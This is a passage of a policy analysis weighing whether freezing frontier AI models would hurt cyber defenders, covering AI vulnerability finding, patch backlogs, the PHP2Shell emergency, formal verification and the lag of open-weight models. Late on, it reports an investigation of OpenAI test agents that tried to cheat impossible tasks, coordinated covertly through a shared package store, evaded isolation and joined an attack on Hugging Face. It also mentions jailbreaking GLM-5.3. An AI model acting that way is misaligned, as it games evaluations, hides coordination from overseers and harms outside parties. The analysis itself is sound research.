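The usual reply is that defenders need exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Semgrep makes this point, and Epoch AI suggests that such proof partly explains Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms. Exploits also help defenders decide which flaws to fix first. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies with early access, said the model could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor bugs mattered. Stenberg has found the demonstrations in AI-written reports very useful, and especially praised the one for October's high-severity flaw.

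But a defender can often prove a flaw exists without building an exploit. For memory errors, making the program crash under a checker is enough. Opus 4.6, which could hardly build exploits, sent Firefox 112 bugs confirmed this way, all of them real. In the Chrome benchmark, every model tested could at least trigger the flaws it was given. Frontier skill therefore matters less for showing that a memory error exists than for judging how dangerous it is. It may matter more for logic errors, which often cause no crash.

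A team that relies on exploits as proof will also overlook some real flaws. Mythos Preview found a memory error in the software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' programs apart, but could not build a working exploit for it. A team that fixed only the flaws it could exploit would have left that one open to a more skilled attacker.

On this evidence, a global freeze just before Mythos Preview would have denied attackers a large gain in exploit building, but it would also have denied defenders some help with triage and with the subtlest flaws. A regulator could not have preserved those benefits for defenders by allowing a version without the offensive skill, because Anthropic had not trained that skill separately and it came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

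## What AI has found in deployed software, and how much was fixed

A flaw that a model finds stays dangerous until someone fixes it in the software people use. Google, Anthropic and others have run AI systems on deployed software since 2024 and published some figures for how many flaws the systems found and how many the maintainers patched. These figures are the best evidence on whether defenders turn their AI capability into protection.

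### Big Sleep

Google's Project Zero, a team that has hunted for zero-days since 2014, built an early scaffold for this work that gave a language model the tools a human researcher would use: a code browser, a place to run short Python scripts, and a debugger, which shows what a program is doing when it fails. Project Zero and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind developed the scaffold into an agent called Big Sleep. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) reports that Big Sleep had found its first flaw in real software by November 2024.

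That flaw was in SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and browsers. Project Zero gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes that the changes had not fixed. This is easier than an open-ended search, because programmers often make the same mistake in several places. The agent found a memory error, and SQLite's developers fixed it the day they learned of it, before it appeared in an official release. Project Zero then fuzzed the code for 150 processor-hours without finding the flaw. Big Sleep found it with a model available in 2024, so defenders could still do the same under a freeze today.

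In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw (CVE-2025-6965), which attackers already knew about and were about to use. Joyce (2025), the head of Google's threat intelligence group, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that the group had information about the planned attack. Without Big Sleep, she added, a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, knowing that an attack might come soon.

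These defenders had a hint about which flaw to look for, whereas the searchers in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model look at random. Such a hint can help more than a better AI model.

Google published the flaw's number, so anyone can confirm that the flaw was real. It did not name the attackers or their target, or explain how it had learned of the plan, so outsiders can't check that somebody was about to exploit the flaw. Google sells threat intelligence and AI models, so it benefits from the story. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said this was probably the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

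In August 2025 Google listed a first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found, mostly in open-source programs such as the video tool FFmpeg. The numbers Anthropic reported the next spring were about a thousand times larger.

### Project Glasswing's results

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, Anthropic reported that the roughly 50 organisations that first got Claude Mythos Preview through the project found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software within weeks. Most of those flaws are still secret, but Anthropic published more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects.

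The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be as serious as the model had rated them.

In a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) reported that Anthropic had by then privately disclosed 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97. Anthropic (2026) has since updated its dashboard, most recently on 2 November.

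| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number without a patch tripled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3 a day. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws now, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the rest at that rate.

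The rate of patching has not improved either. By late August, the count was 26,153 suspected flaws and 421 patches. Patches averaged about 3.4 a day from May to late August and 3.1 a day from then to November. Over the same two periods, new suspected flaws rose from about 33 a day to more than 170. Part of that rise may come from a change in counting, since the May figure covered only Mythos Preview and the November one covers every Claude model.

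In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and most of that time was left. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably undercounted the patches. And open-source maintainers were already overloaded.

The first of these reasons no longer explains much. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and by 2 November all of those reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 967 would still have no patch. The true number may be somewhat lower, because some of the 1,596 were duplicates.

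The totals make the situation look worse than it is in one respect, because maintainers seem to fix the worst flaws first, and it may be sensible to leave minor bugs for later. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%).

Anthropic's reported average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw can't hold for all the flaws it reports. In a steady queue, the number of items waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. With 21 reports a day and a two-week wait, about 300 flaws would be waiting for a patch, but the actual number is 4,458. The two-week average probably includes only flaws already patched, which leaves out the slowest cases.

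### Doubts about the data

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and thought there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Anthropic withholds the details of unpatched flaws because publishing them would help attackers. To make its claims partly checkable, it keeps a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a tiny change to the document produces a different code. Anthropic publishes the hash of each finding when it commits to reporting it, and releases the details once the disclosure period is over. Anyone can then compute the hash of those details and compare it with the published one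 to check that Anthropic hasn't altered them. This guards against a company inventing findings afterwards, but outsiders still can't tell from the ledger how many of the findings under embargo are real or important.

A researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws in late August, while its ledger showed only 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The ledger also had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

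Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. An earlier VulnCheck review described such a case in OpenSSL, where AISLE had found a flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. A finding that waits in a queue for months may be useless by the time a maintainer reads it.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November update removed many reported findings that duplicated others, so the total was lower than in October. If the May total also contained duplicates, the number of distinct reports has grown faster than the table suggests.

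The share of findings that reviewers confirmed had risen to 94.2% by November, but this includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer will never fix, for example because no attacker could reach them. The curl team applied a stricter test and accepted one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in its first Mythos report. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slower one.

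These doubts are about how much Mythos Preview has found and how much of it matters. They do little to weaken the finding that patching is slow, because even if a large share of the reports are trivial or duplicated, maintainers still have to read them to find that out.

### What holds up the fixes

The outside firms that review Anthropic's findings are the first bottleneck. They reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. By November they had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received reports on only 1,862 of them. Some of the remaining 4,147 were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many others are real bugs that it has not yet had the capacity to report. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review, in some cases at their request.

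How quickly a reported vulnerability is fixed depends on who owns the code. Anthropic wrote that companies using Claude Security, its commercial scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code within three weeks. That is about 100 a day, roughly thirty times the rate for the open-source projects. The companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy and which is weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies being able to tell their own engineers to fix the code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough, since nobody has published how serious those 2,100 flaws were.

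Open-source maintainers also have to review security reports that other people write with AI. The team that handles these reports for the programming language PHP published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October, and closed 106 reports as harmless, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, according to Daubois (2026) in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*. Daubois, a member of the team, says that reports take much less effort to write with AI, but that ruling out a bad one takes as long as confirming a real one. If so, the team spent most of its reviewing time on reports that led to no advisory.

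Maintainers also test a fix on many systems before they release it, because one that stops an attack but breaks a thousand websites may do more harm than the flaw would have.

After that, users still have to install the patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls organisations that are slow to install patches "trailing-edge", and suggests that the delay can be a rational choice. If an attack takes skilled people weeks to prepare, criminals won't bother with a small firm, and the firm saves money by neglecting its defences. AI removes this protection by making attacks easy enough to be worth aiming at small targets. It also lets attackers turn a new patch into an exploit sooner, so a firm that installs patches as quickly as today's best defenders might still be too slow.

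### The PHP2Shell emergency

PHP, which an estimated 70% of websites use, faced nearly all of these difficulties in October 2026. The PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker with no account run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank history. The foundation pays some of PHP's developers and ends the history by asking for money, so it has a reason to stress how few people it has.

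The more serious flaw was in how PHP handles a web request that reaches its memory limit. If this happened while PHP was preparing a piece of data, PHP could later treat the unfinished data as complete, which corrupted its memory. In the other flaw, an error could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, which a later request could misuse.

A PHP developer noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing a flaw from a conventional security audit. The team suspected that an attacker could exploit the problem but did not know how. It worked out several fixes, but all had drawbacks. Some would have broken existing programs or given attackers a new way to crash servers, and others would have required changes to many extensions written by outsiders. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. The foundation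 called this delay a "structural failure".

The delay ended once there was proof that the danger was real. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported an attack that worked with PHP's default settings, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, followed about two weeks later. From then on the fix was the foundation's top priority, and its staff eventually worked on it around the clock, including weekends.

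The release still took 71 days from Calif's report, and information about the flaws leaked in the last two days. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online, so the team moved the release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of the attack. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that on the morning of the release, the software supplier Chainguard put out fixed versions more than six hours early. That gave attackers an early patch to study. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that European and British cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline until they could patch them. Many users also needed packages prepared by a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, to install the fix, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

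Someone else may have known about the flaw before the leak. One of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an apparent attempt to exploit it on 17 October, three days earlier. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaw or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attempts became widespread soon after the patches came out and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

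Two days after the October patches came out, somebody publicly disclosed another flaw that could let attackers run code on PHP servers. PHP was still preparing the fix on the morning of 19 November, nearly four weeks later (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). That day's release patched seven critical flaws, including one that an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell had left open (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

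OpenAI and Calif drew different lessons about the role of AI. OpenAI paid for Calif's audit through its Patch the Planet programme and presented the result as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but said it had needed only generally available models and that knowledge of PHP's past bugs mattered more than the model. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits PHP's maintainers with leading the work on the fixes.

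Both sides of the argument over caps can use this case. For about two years, the obstacle was a decision that people could not make and no model could have made for them. The decision became easy once researchers used a recent model to build a working attack. This is the best example so far of exploit building helping defenders, because the team already knew about the weakness and lacked only proof that it mattered. A freeze imposed before the summer of 2026 might have delayed that proof for both Calif and attackers, but a freeze now would not take GPT-5.6 Sol away from either.

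### Whether stronger models help when fixing is the limit

Under the queue models above, a freeze on better bug finders would do little harm to maintainers who already can't keep up with reports. Anthropic likewise wrote in its May update that progress used to be limited by finding vulnerabilities and is now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching them.

The usual reply is that AI also writes patches. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners use Mythos Preview for this. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that also writes patches. It looks for the cause of a flaw, proposes a change, and uses tests, fuzzing and a second model's criticism to check that the change works and breaks nothing else. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and human researchers reviewed each one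 before submitting it.

How much this helps depends on what share of the work is writing the patch. In an invented example, a fix takes a maintainer ten hours: two to confirm the report, three to write the patch, four to review and test it, and one to release it. A model that wrote every patch instantly would cut the total to seven hours, so maintainers could finish about 43% more fixes. If the model also halved the time for confirming, reviewing and testing, the total would fall to four hours and maintainers could finish two and a half times as many fixes as before. For the projects that Anthropic scans, that would mean about 8 patches a day against 21 new reports, so the backlog would still grow, though more slowly.

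The PHP team uses Daybreak Red, an OpenAI model available only to approved defenders, to test whether a reported attack works and to group reports that have the same cause. A person still tries to reproduce every issue, sets its severity and writes or reviews every patch, according to Daubois. The team could hand more of this work to a model if it trusted the model enough, but there are reasons for caution. PHP's October fix was incomplete, and the wrong patches in the AI Cyber Challenge often passed every automatic check.

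Better models could earn more of that trust, and delaying them is the most plausible way for a freeze to hurt defenders who are short of time. However, there is little published evidence on how fast models are improving in this respect. The fastest patching that Anthropic has reported came from companies using a weaker model on code they controlled. For volunteer projects, paying more maintainers would probably produce more patches in the next year than a stronger model would. Writing about its own emergency, the PHP Foundation said that several people could not have worked on the fix full time without its funding.

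Defenders with plenty of engineers have more to lose from a freeze. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox after testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the increase may not be due entirely to the newer model. Even so, its engineers evidently had time to fix far more flaws than the older model had found. A freeze before Mythos Preview might therefore have left many of those flaws unfixed.

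Project Glasswing's partners also run Mythos Preview on new code before they release it. If the model catches a flaw at that stage, nobody has to write an advisory or install a patch. The benefit builds up slowly because most of the world's software has already been released.

### Proofs that software has no such flaws

The best case for stronger models rests on a different method, formal verification, in which AI proves that a program is free of a whole class of flaws. Such a proof covers every input of a given kind, not only those someone has tested.

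For example, to prove that the echo server from the beginning never sends stray memory, one must show that the claimed length never exceeds the actual length when the program reaches the instruction to send bytes. The proof fails for the original code at the point where the check is missing. The patched code returns before reaching that instruction if the claimed length is too large, so the condition holds for every pair of lengths, including those nobody would think to test.

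Proofs about real programs are much longer, and writing them used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had Claude write proofs for 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

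The fuzzing service already had small test programs that feed input to each library. The researchers converted these into formal statements that the program would never crash, which Claude then had to prove. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes the method in more detail. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. The proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

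Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In a separate, more ambitious exercise, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published specification, which is a much stronger result than showing that the code never crashes.

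A proof checker, which is a small conventional program, tests every step of the 180 million lines of proof, which nobody could review by hand. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted this use of AI ten months earlier. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People then need to review only the statement that the model proved. Proofs could therefore avoid much of the human review that now delays patches, although maintainers still have to accept any changes to the code.

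However, the guarantees apply only to 239 entry points in the libraries and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Most web servers use other kinds of processor, and a program compiled for one of those needs its own proof because its instructions are different. The test programs also used a single thread, doing one thing at a time, so the proofs don't rule out errors that occur when several operations interfere with one another. The proofs also don't cover flaws that cause no crash, such as a leak of patient records. To rule out such a leak, someone would have to specify exactly who may see which records.

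Companies that would profit from wider use of these methods are more hopeful. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a firm that does formal verification for clients, argues that security may come to depend on proving that vulnerabilities are absent rather than racing to patch the next one. This would mean finding every flaw of a certain kind at once, which would put defenders at the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where attackers have nothing left to find.

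A proof is also less useful to an attacker than a bug report. An attacker who learns that a library has no memory errors learns only where not to look. Trying to prove that code has no such errors can reveal a bug to whoever tries, but a defender can do this before releasing the code. Of the uses of AI described so far, this one favours defenders most.

If a freeze began now, defenders could still use the models that wrote these proofs to verify many more libraries. The freeze might keep them from verifying browsers, whole operating systems and programs that run many operations at once, which are far larger and harder to describe. It is uncertain how much stronger a model would have to be to do that. Because the checker catches every mistake, engineers can make up for some weakness in a model by breaking a proof into smaller steps and running more attempts. But the reasoning skill that writes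 proofs also helps a model find and exploit flaws, so a law that let general models improve until they could verify a browser would also let them get better at attacking it.

Formally verifying software would not remove the delay in installing it either. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* accepts that formal verification may work for some well-equipped companies but argues that most could not benefit from it. A proof about the current version of libexpat does not protect a hospital running a ten-year-old version.

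## What attackers have, and how fast capabilities reach them

An unpatched flaw does harm only when somebody exploits it. People who say a cap would disarm defenders assume that attackers would keep or gain capability under it. Whether that is true depends on which models attackers use and whether the cap covers the laboratories that train those models.

### What investigators have seen

Early in 2025, AI gave attackers little that was new. Groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea used language models to troubleshoot code and research vulnerabilities, but mostly failed to get past the models' safeguards or gain new abilities, according to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*.

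In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, although it sometimes invented results, so the group had to check its work.

Six months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported what Google believed was the first case of an attacker using a zero-day exploit developed with AI. The flaw, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web, let someone who already had a password skip the second step of a login. It was a mistake in the program's logic, which a fuzzer would probably have missed. Google says criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. It told the tool's developers about the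 flaw and thinks it may have foiled the plan.

Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw a North Korean group send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. But most attackers use models much as other people do, for research and troubleshooting.

Attackers get access to commercial models by registering accounts automatically, abusing free trials and using middlemen who provide anonymous access. This effort counts somewhat against Saxe's view that attackers can manage without American companies' closed models. They would have less reason to make it if open-weight models served them equally well, though free use of someone else's processors is also attractive.

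In June 2026, the cyber security chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that adversaries were already using AI to move faster, and that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. CyberScoop reported that the chiefs expected advanced hacking capabilities to become widely available within the year, and that they cited no classified evidence. They also gave no figures on how often attackers use AI.

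### How common such attacks are

These cases show that criminals and governments use AI in attacks, but they are poor evidence of how often. Google recognised the criminals' script as AI-written partly by its neat, textbook-like code, long explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had made up. An attacker who removed these signs would be harder to detect.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, said that for every zero-day his team can trace to AI "there are probably many more out there", according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*. He may well be right, but this is a guess, because nobody has measured how often analysts recognise AI in the attacks that use it. Each known case would stand for about ten attacks if they recognise it in one out of ten, and about a thousand if they recognise it in one out of a thousand.

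The script's style is good evidence that a model wrote it, but a person could have found the flaw by hand and then asked a model for the code. Google said it had high confidence that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the script, and pointed out that frontier models are good at spotting this kind of mistake.

Reported cases also depend on which systems investigators can monitor. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, and Google can see how people use Gemini and inspect the networks of clients who call it in after a break-in, but neither can monitor an open-weight model running on an attacker's own machine. If attackers moved to such models, reported cases might fall while attacks rose.

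The reports also leave it unclear whether a cap would have stopped the attackers. Google doubted that the criminals had used Gemini but did not name the model they did use. The espionage campaign is easier to judge because the group used a closed model, so Anthropic could ban its accounts. Anthropic could not have done that if the group had downloaded a model.

### How far open-weight models trail

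The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long it takes for open-weight models, which attackers can download, to match the hacking abilities of closed models. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suited a technically minded beginner, and the hardest suited someone with ten years' experience. AISI also ran models ten times on the simulated 32-step network attack it had used to test Mythos Preview. It then looked for an earlier closed model that had performed about as well as the open-weight one and compared their release dates.

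Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Level it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
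| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of benchmarks | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. In the earlier example, where defenders patch half of the remaining flaws every 60 days, a seven-month lead would leave 88 of 1,000 flaws open and a four-month lead would leave 250.

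These figures compare models on the day the open one comes out, when the gap is smallest. If no better open-weight model appears for three months while closed models keep improving, a four-month gap becomes seven. Recently the wait for a better open model has been short. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the open-weight Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had led in June, and GLM-5.3 followed in August.

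Other details make the gap look less reassuring. AISI did not try to get the best out of the open-weight models, and a determined attacker would, so it probably underrated them slightly. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro also cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, on tasks that both models always solved. An attacker who waited five months for the open-weight model could therefore attack about 45 times as many targets for the same money, at least with simple attacks.

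AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. Within five months, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in doubts about open models. Barry's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag suggests a less complete catch-up, because it puts GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 can probably do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less well.

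Open-weight models may be further behind in hacking than in overall capability, where Epoch AI put their average lag since January 2026 at four months. A single figure for the lag can therefore be wrong for the skill a defender is worried about.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

A model's weights are its parameters, stored as numbers in a file. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, add new safeguards or switch the model off. These measures all depend on controlling access to the file, so AISI describes the risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights as irreversible.

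Before releasing a model, developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but that training only changes some of the model's weights, and someone who has the weights can change them again. Often an attacker doesn't need to alter the weights at all. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

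According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks so that security partners could test the model, then published them under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them. Two weeks is a very short lead, since about 85% of the flaws in the worked example would still be open by then.

Inspectors enforcing a rollback would find copies harder to track down as smaller models improved. By August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics cards were matching frontier models' performance within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The permanence of downloaded copies also helps defenders, because a company that has built its defences on one can keep using it even if the supplier withdraws the model.

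### A cap on American companies alone

If only the United States adopted a freeze and foreign laboratories kept their present pace, defenders would lose their lead in four to seven months.

What happened next would depend on how those laboratories make progress. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies called it the "core" of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. If they are right, the companies would slow down once they had caught up, because there would be no better American model to copy.

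*GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, explains Z.ai's success more simply. It says the company is very good at its work and has developed this line of models for longer than almost anyone else in the industry. Both explanations could be partly right, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much each contributes.

Suppose America freezes its models for a year, and foreign laboratories start five months behind and catch up in five months. If they keep the same pace for the remaining seven months, attackers will end the year with models seven months ahead of the American ones. If foreign laboratories slow to half that pace because they have no newer American models to copy, the lead will be three and a half months. In both cases, defenders will be worse off than attackers unless they can use the foreign models too.

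Supporters of an American cap could hope that China would copy it, or that the United States would use the time to negotiate. That may be a good reason to accept the disadvantage, but the disadvantage starts within months, and arms negotiations have often taken years.

### A global freeze, and a leaking one

Under a worldwide freeze, attackers would keep the models they had already downloaded and would probably continue to gain capabilities for a while. If a treaty stopped everyone at the level of the best closed models, open-weight developers could keep working until they reached it. At the measured rate, that would take four to seven months, after which defenders would have no lead. To preserve the lead, the treaty would also have to ban publishing weights much stronger than GLM-5.3's. Defenders with access to closed models could then stay ahead until someone stole or leaked one.

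A cap's effect also depends on which kinds of training the law counts. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and said that all the improvement came from further training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A cap that counted only the first, largest stage of training would not have covered this further training, but a cap on total computation across all stages might have restricted it, depending on the limit.

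A freeze would favour any developers who secretly broke it. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, so governments and the companies they protect are the most likely to cheat. Their intelligence services could then find software flaws that law-abiding defenders' models would miss, and nobody would warn the software's maintainers. Criminal gangs would gain nothing from a secret model until it leaked or the government shared it. A freeze that some governments secretly broke could therefore protect a hospital fairly well against extortion and still leave a foreign ministry more exposed to spies.

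How much more exposed defenders would be would depend on how much development continued in secret. A secret programme would have to buy processors and recruit researchers without attracting attention, and it could no longer copy rivals' newest models if rivals had stopped building them, so it might advance slowly. But rivals would not know how far it had got, and a government that suspected another of cheating would be tempted to cheat as well.

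### An attack that began inside a laboratory

So far, the attackers have been people who obtained a model and misused it. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, nobody told the intruders to attack. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

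OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents assigned those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but some noticed traces of others in a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board.

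About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there within a week. They soon worked out how to produce the required data without doing the tasks, but believed the scoring system would check how they had produced it. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues understood, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to evade.

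The three investigators took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents because they had so much material, and they described those agents as often unreliable. These limits affect the finer details more than the basic facts, which OpenAI does not dispute.

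Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a short summary under the same title, that the main model in the attack was an internal one. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The break-in is a good argument for limits on development, because a freeze before OpenAI trained the internal model would have prevented most of it. Rules on who may use a model would not have helped, since the agents were already inside the company that made them.

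Hugging Face's team traced the intruder with GLM-5.2, which was some months behind the frontier, so in this case a weaker model was good enough to defend against a frontier one. But a freeze early enough to stop the internal model might also have stopped GLM-5.2, leaving the team with an older model. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May.

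OpenAI could also have prevented the attack by isolating the agents properly, without limiting the model. Under a freeze, laboratories would still test their existing models and could still make mistakes. But a stronger model is harder to contain if it is better at finding ways out, so each new generation needs better containment than the last.

### Whether existing models are already enough

A cap can therefore reduce the threats defenders face, both from people with stolen or downloaded models and from the laboratories' own agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May that frontier models still struggle with the complicated permission rules in large companies' systems. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack, even though the network had no defenders. If progress stopped everywhere, attackers would have to work around these weaknesses with better scaffolds and more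 human effort.

Critics can answer that attackers already have models good enough to do serious harm. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what a fix was for and built an attack that could steal files and saved passwords from anyone who opened a malicious web page. It did this for six recent releases, and no freeze would take that ability away from attackers.

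This is a strong argument against expecting a cap to make software safe, but a weaker one against the cap itself, because a stronger model could do more harm than GLM-5.3. An attacker with GLM-5.3 can exploit a flaw after Mozilla has published the fix, while one with a better model might find the flaw before Mozilla does. A cap would have little benefit if present models could already do nearly all the damage that AI ever could, but the gap between GLM-5.2's performance and Mythos Preview's on the simulated network is a reason to doubt that they can.

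Defenders also don't necessarily need stronger models to deal with the ones attackers have. The agencies behind the June warning recommended using AI for defence, but their practical advice was to disconnect systems that needn't be online, patch faster, replace unsupported software and control who can log in. They acknowledged that none of this was new. Mozilla could close most of the gap that Ament and colleagues exploited if it delivered fixes sooner after publishing them.

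## When defenders lost access: the June 2026 suspension and later pauses

For 18 days in June 2026, a US government order kept most defenders from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The episode is the closest thing to a natural experiment on what happens when defenders lose frontier AI.

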